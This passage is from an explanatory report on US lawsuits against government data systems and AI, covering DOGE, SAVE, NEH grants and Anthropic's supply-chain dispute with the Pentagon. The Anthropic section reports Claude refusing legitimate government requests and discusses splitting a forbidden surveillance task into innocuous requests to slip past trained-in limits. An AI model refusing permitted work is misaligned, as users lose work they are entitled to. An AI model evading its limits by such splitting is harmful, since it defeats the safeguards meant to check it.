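Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency action, the plaintiff also needs to challenge a final decision with legal consequences. *Trump v. California* (2026) concerned a presidential order that told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to compile lists of each state's citizens. In August the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead while it appealed. The Court described the order as an internal directive that required nothing of anyone outside the executive branch.

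Software makes this requirement harder to meet because an agency can start using a tool without publishing anything. A suit against the department's use of AI in general would probably fail. A claimant would do better to challenge the decision to freeze payments on the basis of ClaimSort's scores, or the public notice that allowed the program to use certain records.

The plaintiff then has to show that the decision broke the law. These are the main ways to do so:

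| Claim | What the plaintiff argues | How it might apply to ClaimSort |
|---|---|---|
| APA: contrary to law | Another statute forbids the action | A benefits law requires a warning before payments stop |
| APA: arbitrary | The agency ignored a serious problem or gave no good reason | Officials knew that staff reversed a fifth of the freezes and changed nothing |
| Privacy Act | The agency shared records improperly or without public notice | The program uses medical files collected for another purpose |
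| Due process | The agency took away a benefit without a fair chance to object | The letter to the claimant gives no reason for the freeze |
| Free speech | The agency punished someone for a viewpoint | The program gives higher scores to people who criticize the department |

Plaintiffs often combine the Privacy Act with the APA because the Privacy Act's remedies are narrow. A person can sue to see or correct a record, or for damages after a willful violation, but the Supreme Court held in 2012 that these damages don't cover emotional distress. The APA lets plaintiffs ask a judge to stop an agency from sharing data. The government often replies that plaintiffs are limited to the Privacy Act's remedies.

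### Evidence, remedies and appeals

In an APA case, the judge normally works from the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made the decision. Plaintiffs with constitutional claims have a better chance of getting discovery, which can include internal emails and sworn questioning of officials.

Courts can limit discovery about teams close to the president. In June 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the evidence that a watchdog group could gather about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Gives DOGE Access to Social Security Data*, the majority faulted a judge for requiring the government to disclose DOGE's internal recommendations and say whether officials followed them. Anyone suing over an AI system will want similar evidence about what the software recommended and how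 often staff agreed. An ordinary department has a weaker claim to secrecy than a team that reports to the president, but its lawyers will probably cite the order.

A judge who rules for the plaintiff can issue an injunction, which orders officials to do something or stop doing it. Under the APA, the judge can also order vacatur, which cancels the agency's decision for everyone. If a judge vacated the decision to launch ClaimSort, the department would have to go back to its old way of checking claims, even for people who weren't part of the lawsuit.

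Vacatur became more important on June 27, 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions to protect people who did not sue. The justices left open whether judges can vacate an agency's action for everyone. Plaintiffs who want broad protection can therefore ask for vacatur or bring a class action, in which a few people represent everyone in the same position.

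The losing side can appeal and ask for a stay, which suspends the ruling during the appeal. If the appeals court refuses, the government can ask the Supreme Court for an emergency order, which Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025* describes as an order in a case that hasn't gone through the usual procedures. An appeal can take a year or more, so whether a court grants a stay often determines whether a system runs during the period that matters to the plaintiffs.

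### DOGE and the Social Security records

A stay, which pauses a lower court's order, can determine whether the government gets access to data during a lawsuit. In 2025 DOGE staff sought broad access to the Social Security Administration's files, which hold sensitive data on nearly everyone in the country. Unions and a retirees' group sued, and Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, restricted the access. On April 30 the Fourth Circuit appeals court voted 9 to 6 not to pause her order, according to KSL's *Supreme Court allows DOGE broad access to Social Security data*. The Justice Department argued that she was wrongly deciding which employees needed data to modernize the agency's systems. The Supreme Court later allowed the access.

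On June 6 the Supreme Court sided with DOGE 6–3 and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit (OPB, *Supreme Court grants DOGE access to confidential Social Security records*, 2025). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned of "grave privacy risks" and objected that DOGE was getting access before the courts had decided whether that access was legal (Fortune, 2025).

Much of what DOGE had done came out later. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that DOGE staff had put a copy of the agency's master file on Social Security numbers on a cloud server without proper security controls. The agency said it knew of no breach. In January 2026 the Justice Department had to correct statements it had made to the Maryland court. It disclosed that DOGE staff had shared agency data through an outside service the agency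 had not approved, and that one of them had signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to examine voter rolls for fraud.

Both events took place in March 2025, and the justices ruled without knowing about them. We can't tell whether the disclosures would have changed any votes. They do show why judges should be cautious about an agency's early assurances on who has seen its data, since here the agency itself did not know.

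The plaintiffs won on one point in 2026, when the full Fourth Circuit ruled that exposing someone's Social Security records without authorization is a real injury, even if the person doesn't know about it. Earlier, a panel of the same court had let DOGE access records at other agencies, partly because it doubted that people whose records were exposed this way had standing to sue.

### SAVE, the citizenship-checking system

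The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) began in 1986 to help agencies check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Officials usually looked up one person at a time by immigration number, so the system held little about people born in the United States. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to help states check the citizenship of registered voters. Two months later DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload whole voter lists. The new system matches records and is not AI, but it is a good test of how courts treat a government system that screens millions of people at once.

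A state uploads each voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number. DHS passes these to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a match and returns a citizenship code. If the code suggests that the voter isn't a citizen and DHS has an immigration number, SAVE searches other federal databases and DHS staff may review the results. If SAVE can't confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof.

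The citizenship code is the weak point. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and nobody has to tell the Social Security Administration about the change. Its files therefore still list some citizens as noncitizens.

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting group, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in September 2025. The system's status then changed several times:

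| Date | What happened | Effect on the expanded system |
|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2025 | Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refuses early relief | It keeps running |
| June 22, 2026 | She rules it unlawful and vacates it | DHS turns it off |
| July 7, 2026 | A federal judge in Florida enforces a settlement | DHS must restore it for four states |
| September 4, 2026 | The appeals court in Washington, D.C., refuses a stay | The June ruling stays in force |
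| September 25, 2026 | The Supreme Court grants a stay | DHS can use it again everywhere |

Judge Sooknanan refused early relief because the plaintiffs had not yet shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. States ran about 60 million voter checks between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and by then the plaintiffs had found people whom SAVE had wrongly flagged. Four naturalized citizens in Texas had received letters threatening to cancel their voter registrations. The state canceled some of these registrations, and two were still canceled when the voters gave their statements. The government suggested that the League had sought out such people and enrolled them as members. The judge replied that the government had offered no evidence of this and had not explained why it would matter.

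The early motion's one effect was to prompt the government to give public notice of the changes. DHS had launched the new system in May 2025 without publishing the notice that the Privacy Act requires. DHS and the Social Security Administration published notices only after the hearing on the motion, and they made the changes effective before the public could comment.

### The ruling against SAVE

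In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found three main violations. The system disclosed records that the Social Security Act makes confidential, broke the Privacy Act's sharing limits and notice rules, and was arbitrary.

Some of the best evidence came from the agencies' internal privacy reviews of July and September 2025, which described the changes as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned that gaps in the Social Security data could produce "incomplete or false results". Texas did not dispute that in Travis County, which includes Austin, a quarter of the people flagged as noncitizens had already proved their citizenship.

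The government said that few voters were affected. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that, by the government's count, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or fewer than one in 2,000. If a quarter of those flags were wrong, as in Travis County, about 7,000 of the flagged voters would be citizens, though one county is a poor basis for a national estimate. The judge said the total didn't matter for standing because an organization needs only one injured member.

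Her order vacated the expanded system and both notices. It left the earlier version of SAVE in place, so states could still check people one at a time.

### The conflicting order in Florida

Florida and three other states had sued DHS in 2024, during the Biden administration, because they thought the old SAVE was too limited. The Trump administration settled in November 2025, two months after the League sued, and DHS promised to provide the Social Security searches and bulk uploads that the League was asking Judge Sooknanan to stop. A federal court in Florida approved the settlement in December.

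After DHS turned the expanded system off in June 2026, the states asked the Florida court to enforce the settlement, and the court ordered DHS to restore both functions for them. The League and EPIC joined that case and appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida. Judge Sooknanan put off deciding whether to enforce her own order until that appeal is over.

An agency that wants to keep a disputed system can therefore settle with people who also want it, then argue that a court requires it to continue. This doesn't show that DHS settled for this reason, since the states sued before the expansion existed. The Florida judge never decided whether the system was legal. Plaintiffs have reason to watch for related cases and try to join them before the agency settles.

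### Why the Supreme Court revived SAVE

In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused the government's request for a stay by 2 votes to 1. The government had spent months arguing that immigration laws overrode the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule, but didn't argue that SAVE complied with the rule until after it had lost. Judge Sooknanan invited the government to file a motion explaining why she should consider the late arguments, but it went straight to the appeals court.

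The two judges in the majority also doubted that the new arguments would work. The government said SAVE doesn't disclose Social Security numbers, but when a state submits only the last four digits and there is a match, the Social Security Administration sends DHS the full number. The majority also noted that states could still use the old system. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, partly because the ruling conflicted with the Florida order.

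The government applied to the Supreme Court for a stay four days later. In its *DHS v League of Women Voters Stay Application* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security objected that Judge Sooknanan had "universally vacated" the system, although the government had not argued in the appeals court that her order was too broad.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court granted the stay on September 25 by 6 votes to 3. The Court agreed that the plaintiffs probably had standing, because one League member was a citizen in Louisiana whose Social Security file still listed her as a noncitizen, and having to prove her citizenship would be an injury. But the majority thought the plaintiffs would probably lose on the law.

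The majority relied on a 1996 immigration statute. Two of its clauses forbid anyone from restricting the exchange of immigration information with DHS "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority reasoned that Congress must therefore have authorized the exchange, since officials would otherwise have to break either that statute or the privacy laws. Judge Sooknanan had read the clause on citizenship information as only stopping officials from blocking an exchange, not as permitting one that another law forbids. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that when a privacy law forbids a disclosure, the restriction comes from the law itself, and the clauses apply only to restrictions by people and agencies.

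The majority's reading fits the broad wording, but it does not easily explain why Congress, in the same 1996 law, wrote detailed limits on using Social Security data to check workers' status. Those limits would have had little purpose if another section already allowed unrestricted sharing. The appeals court made a similar point about a neighboring clause.

The Supreme Court's stay leaves the case undecided and lasts until the appeals court rules and the justices deal with any further appeal. The reasoning depends on a statute about citizenship and immigration status, so it would not help a department that fed medical records into ClaimSort. The finding on standing should help plaintiffs in other cases, because it treats the effort of correcting a mistake in a government database as an injury.

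The timing hurt the plaintiffs' case. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. In 2025 the government had used that rule to argue that the League faced no imminent harm. In September 2026 the justices accepted that officials needed the expanded system during those 90 days to check individual voters. The dissent objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens whom SAVE wrongly flags.

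The lawsuit exposed the agencies' internal warnings and forced DHS to switch off a national system for about three months, although a second court ordered exceptions after two weeks. The lawsuit reached the third level of effect (changed practice), but the change did not last.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds historical research, museums, documentaries and similar work. In April 2025 it ended more than 1,400 grants, most of them awarded under President Biden. DOGE staff drove the cuts and used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to end.

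The American Historical Association and two other scholarly groups sued in New York. The Authors Guild brought a separate suit, and both cases went to Judge Colleen McMahon. The plaintiffs obtained internal records and questioned DOGE staff under oath. On March 6, 2026, they asked for judgment based on that evidence, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026).

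According to the testimony, a DOGE staff member gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the administration opposed. The chatbot answered yes or no with a brief reason. Staff also searched for keywords. Peer reviewers had spent months choosing the projects, but ChatGPT was given only the short descriptions.

On May 7 Judge McMahon ruled that the DOGE grant terminations were unconstitutional. She found that DOGE "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to carry out the cuts, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). The government has wide freedom to choose which new projects to fund, but much less freedom to cancel grants because it dislikes the views it thinks they express.

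The government argued that any improper classification was ChatGPT's and not an official's. This failed because officials chose the tool, wrote the question and ended the grants based on the answers. A constitutional claim of this kind depends on why the government acted, and the question that staff typed into the chatbot was good evidence of the government's reasons. Errors by the chatbot didn't help the defense either. If ChatGPT wrongly labeled a project as DEI, the grantee still lost the money because the government thought the project expressed a view it disliked.

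Officials could have more success blaming the software if ClaimSort were meant only to find fraud but froze far more payments to Black claimants. The Supreme Court has held that unequal results alone don't prove unconstitutional discrimination, and the plaintiff has to show that officials intended it. Officials who never knew how the program reached its scores could say that they had no such intent. The claimant would probably do better with an APA claim that the department acted arbitrarily by relying on a program it had not tested.

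This makes the grants case a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. It was unusually easy to prove because a person had asked a chatbot a short question in plain English, and a record of the question survived. A fraud model trained on years of claims has no such question behind it, so a plaintiff would need the training data, test results and error rates, which a vendor might claim are trade secrets.

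### Winning without getting paid

Judge McMahon did not order immediate payment of the grants. The Tucker Act sends most claims for money under government contracts to a specialized court, the Court of Federal Claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that federal district judges probably cannot use the APA to make agencies pay out terminated grants. It is less clear how far this applies when the termination violated the Constitution.

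Another group of grantees met the same obstacle in August 2026. *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court blocked a freeze on environmental and infrastructure money but said that agencies can't be forced to pay. Grantees may therefore need one lawsuit to show that the government acted illegally and another to get their money. A large university can afford both, but a small museum may have to close its project before the lawsuits end.

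The government normally has 60 days from a final judgment to appeal. Grantees can check the docket of the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, before relying on the May ruling. A payment, or a letter from the agency reinstating the grant, would be a more useful sign of success.

### Formulas that cut home care

Two older state cases show what discovery can do when nobody has typed a revealing question. Both concern Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, which states run with federal money. The systems used formulas rather than machine learning, but patients couldn't see how they worked, much like people facing an AI system today.

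In 2011 Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. When they asked why, the state said its formula was a trade secret. They sued, and the court made the state disclose it. Experts found that Idaho had built the formula on a small, unreliable set of past records. In 2016 a federal judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the formula produced arbitrary results and that the state had denied people due process. Idaho then agreed in a settlement to develop a better method with input from the people affected.

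In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could have. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours a week, and legal aid lawyers sued on their behalf. The evidence showed mistakes the state had not noticed in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. However, the lawyers won in 2018 on a simpler ground, that the state had not properly told the public about the change or taken comments on it.

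Plaintiffs often win faster on procedural grounds because the judge doesn't have to decide whether the algorithm is sound. But the agency can then repeat the procedure correctly and keep the system. Arkansas soon moved to a new assessment tool from a private company, so people receiving care again had to find out how a score determined their hours. Idaho's patients waited longer for a ruling, but the ruling addressed the formula itself.

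### Arrest requests based on databases

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses requests called detainers to ask local jails to hold people it wants to deport. For years, an ICE center in California issued many detainers after searching databases, without interviewing the person. Gerardo Gonzalez, a U.S. citizen, sued in 2013 after ICE issued a detainer for him because a database wrongly listed his birthplace as Mexico.

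After a trial, a federal judge ruled in 2019 that the databases were too unreliable to justify holding someone, and barred ICE from relying on them alone. An appeals court threw out that order in 2020 because the judge had not properly analyzed whether the databases were unreliable as a whole, but it did not declare them reliable. The case ended in a settlement that took effect in 2025 and requires ICE to have a detainer checked by a reviewer who did not issue it.

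*Gonzalez v. ICE* therefore took about 12 years to produce a check by a second person. Plaintiffs challenging a face-matching or risk-scoring system can expect the same dispute over reliability. A few vivid mistakes may give them standing, but to win they may need an error rate for the whole system. (The section on ICE's facial recognition app covers suits by protesters whose faces agents scanned, and the next section explains why judges defer to the military.)

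### Body scanners at airports

A court can also find that an agency broke the law and leave its system running. In 2010 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made body scanners a standard part of airport screening. Early models produced images that resembled naked bodies. EPIC sued, and in July 2011 the appeals court in Washington ruled that TSA should have asked for public comment first. The judges left the program running because they thought stopping it would disrupt airport security, but they told TSA to correct the error promptly.

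TSA proposed a rule in March 2013, after EPIC had gone back to court over the delay. In March 2016, almost five years after the court's ruling, TSA issued a final rule that let it keep using scanners.

Congress changed the machines much sooner. A law passed in February 2012 required every scanner to have software that marks suspicious spots on a generic body outline instead of showing an image of the passenger. TSA extended the law's deadline to the end of May 2013. One manufacturer couldn't write the software in time, so TSA removed about 250 of that company's machines. Passengers today see the generic outline on the scanner's screen.

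## Lawsuits that touch national security

The citizens whom SAVE wrongly flagged got letters, so they could show a judge what the system had done to them. People whose messages an intelligence agency has searched are rarely notified. If they do find out, the government can ask the judge to keep the evidence out of court, and judges are reluctant to overrule officials on military and intelligence matters. Most of the law on these obstacles comes from surveillance programs older than today's AI, but it would apply equally to an AI system that selected surveillance or strike targets.

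### Proving that the government watched you

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the surveillance law that the House later tried to restrict with riders. They often spoke with people abroad whom the government was likely to be watching. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that they lacked standing because a future injury must be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on several uncertain events. The government would have to target one of their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get approval from the secret court that supervises such surveillance, succeed in collecting the messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations. Some plaintiffs had flown overseas to avoid talking by phone, but the majority held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come.

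The government had assured the justices that someone could still challenge the law, because prosecutors had to notify defendants when they used evidence derived from the surveillance. But prosecutors had not been giving this notice, and the Justice Department sent the first one that October, eight months after the ruling.

A program that ranked Americans for closer surveillance would be at least as hard to challenge. The people at the top of the list wouldn't know they were on it, and under *TransUnion* a score that never leaves the agency may not count as an injury.

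### Evidence the government can withhold

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure could endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognized it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over the crash of a military plane that was testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, and the justices accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report became public about half a century later. It described poor maintenance and revealed little or nothing about the equipment.

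The privilege can also end a case. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2015 for collecting messages from the cables that carry internet traffic. It got further than Amnesty International had because it exchanges so many messages around the world that the NSA had very probably copied some. But in 2021 an appeals court ended the case, reasoning that the NSA couldn't defend itself without revealing how the program worked. An agency could make the same argument in a lawsuit over a targeting model, since the training data might show an enemy what the model looks for.

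### Why judges defer

Judges defer to the executive on national security because they know less about threats than commanders do and a mistaken order could cost lives. They defer most when the dispute concerns an attack. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), the D.C. Circuit refused to consider a suit by the family of two Yemeni men killed in an American drone strike because it regarded the choice of target as a matter for the president and Congress. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the ruling, added in a separate opinion that "congressional oversight is a joke." Courts would probably also refuse to consider a suit by victims' relatives if an AI system picked the wrong target abroad.

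Courts defer less to the government when it acts against someone in the United States who claims a constitutional right. In a 2010 case about aid to terrorist groups, the Supreme Court sided with the government but said that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

### The phone records program

Plaintiffs have overcome these obstacles, most famously in challenging the NSA's collection of phone records. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. In June the *Guardian* published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. It required a division of Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers'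 calls, including the numbers and times but not what people said.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of that division and sued within a week. The leaked order proved that the government had the ACLU's records, the kind of proof Amnesty International had lacked. In May 2015 the Second Circuit ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the program was illegal. The law behind it, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the judges held that this could not mean everyone's calls. They didn't order the NSA to stop, because the law was about to expire and Congress was already debating a replacement. On June 2 President Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection of phone records. The phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court's approval to search them for a specific person or number.

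In a parallel suit in Washington, the conservative activist Larry Klayman won an early ruling against the same program. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2015 because the leaked order named only Verizon's business division, and Klayman used Verizon Wireless.

The NSA ended bulk collection in November 2015 and had stopped using the narrower replacement by 2019. No administration is publicly known to have revived the program, so the change counts as lasting. The Second Circuit deserves only part of the credit, because the privacy board had already called the program illegal, the president had asked Congress to end it, and the law's expiry date forced a vote. The expiry date is the easiest part to copy, since a member of Congress can write one into any law that authorizes an AI system but can't plan for a leak.

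### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business

The main lawsuits over military AI avoided these problems because the government announced the plaintiff's injury on social media. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and have had special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. The Pentagon's terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

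In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and in its January memo it extended that requirement to every AI supplier. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

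On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designations followed on March 3 under two statutes. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the newer statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit, according to Lawfare, a national security law site.

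| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The risk | Sabotage of a national security system, or an attempt to "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage of information technology, or an attempt to "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the company | The statute doesn't require one | Notice and a chance to respond, which can wait in an urgent case |
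| Where the company sues | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | The government won on September 25 |

Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress passed the older one after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks, according to Lawfare. If the Pentagon restricts disclosure of its decision, the older statute bars courts from reviewing actions under "such authority", though Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this. The bar mattered less in the end because the government filed its whole record on the public docket.

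### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. The Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years, during which it granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. It first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who was negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

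The memo had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model doesn't change and that the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down. The government then dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Judge Lin replied that many software vendors could do the same, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use.

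She held that "adversary" and "subvert" in the statute refer to covert attacks, not to a company openly stating its contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The undersecretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael did. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees left out the legally required discussion of less intrusive measures, and Congress did not ask for it. A committee that had demanded it might have exposed the weakness in the record months before the judge did.

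The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The judge granted the company a permanent injunction and set aside the designation, but the Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with the company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the newer statute. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), written by Judge Gregory Katsas, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) Judge Katsas gave two main reasons. First, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Second, a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left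 the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying the company promptly and then letting it respond. The First Amendment claim failed because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

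The two courts described some of the same events very differently. Judge Lin discussed one case of blocked requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nothing suggested malice. In her account, the dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude. The company took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

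The wording of the statutes explains some of the disagreement. A model that declines a task fits "manipulate" more easily than "subvert", and the newer law does not require an adversary. But *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The judges also differed on how much proof to require. Judge Lin looked for a reason to suspect sabotage, while the majority accepted real doubt about whether Claude would perform.

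That doubt is a good reason for a military to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to use an emergency power, since the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary contracting. The government's best answer is that ordinary contracting would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply, but that argument doesn't appear in Michael's memo.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes her dissent as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the statute's definition of a risk. That would support the majority, so the summary probably omits a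 "not" by mistake.

The court had been deferential from the start. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation, weighing what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judges Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

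### Where the two cases stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

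The government appealed Judge Lin's earlier, temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, whose September ruling removed the reason for the delay. The August judgment would need its own appeal, so anyone relying on it should check the Ninth Circuit's docket for both appeals.

Each ruling applies only to its own statute. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts under the newer law, while the California judgment protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. Contractors are in a harder position. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, lists assurances the Justice Department gave in court, such as that contractors could use Claude as a general tool for writing Pentagon software, but those assurances concerned the designation that Judge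 Lin struck down. The industry group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of the rules.

### What the case tests

Both courts decided whether the government may punish a company for refusing to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the government may use AI for those purposes. Even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the Pentagon can still use another company's model for both. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked.

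The outcome still matters for oversight because it determines how much a supplier stands to lose by refusing the government's terms. A supplier that risks only the contract can afford to object. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the penalties took effect, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. A smaller company facing the same threat would probably accept the government's terms.

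The lawsuits also made public months of negotiating emails, Michael's memo, and a description of how the Pentagon tests and runs a commercial model on its own systems, none of which letters and hearings had disclosed.

### Can a supplier's terms limit the government?

The government objects that Anthropic's terms give the company control over military decisions. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which he said would be unworkable in combat. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, made a similar argument in response to the August ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues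 that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that the military can't depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

The argument has force, since nobody elected Anthropic and a company can change its terms whenever its interests change. But it isn't enough to make the government's case, because buyers routinely accept limits in contracts, and a limit that the Pentagon agreed to in advance is not a veto over its operations. Amodei had also publicly acknowledged that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

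Anthropic's contract terms were a weak check in practice. Judge Lin noted that they were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and it could not read the Pentagon's prompts or directly see how the department used Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it. If it then sued for breach of contract, the state secrets privilege could block the case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when secrecy prevents judges from resolving such a case, they should leave both sides where they were.

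A model trained to follow a company's restrictions can refuse a request that the company never sees. Trained-in restrictions are less precise than a contract, however. A model may refuse legitimate work, as happened at the disease agency, or fail to recognize a forbidden use split into ordinary-looking tasks. An analyst could ask for summaries of one person's posts, travel and contacts on different days, and no single request would look like mass surveillance. Trained-in restrictions were also part of the D.C. Circuit's reason for ruling against Anthropic, so a supplier that relies on them may be easier to exclude.

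Supplier terms may have had more effect through publicity than through the contract itself. The Senate committee proposed limits on autonomous weapons less than four months after Anthropic's public refusal, and senators from both parties could cite a company that knew the technology and thought it wasn't ready. Much else was happening, including a war, so the dispute doesn't fully explain the proposal.

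An inspector general could check compliance where the supplier can't. Claude Gov has a monitoring feature that scores users' prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. If the Pentagon keeps them, its inspector general could ask how many prompts scored high, which offices sent them, and whether anyone investigated them.

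## What stopped government algorithms in other countries

American courts have shut down systems that letters, hearings and audits could describe but not stop, though higher courts have sometimes allowed those systems to resume. Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom show how much that pattern depends on American institutions. In all three, the government answers to a parliament where its own parties usually have enough votes to protect it. Australia is the best test because opponents of its Robodebt system tried nearly every available instrument.

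### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt matched records and then did a simple division. It was not AI, but it made the same kind of decision as many AI systems, and people had the same trouble challenging it.

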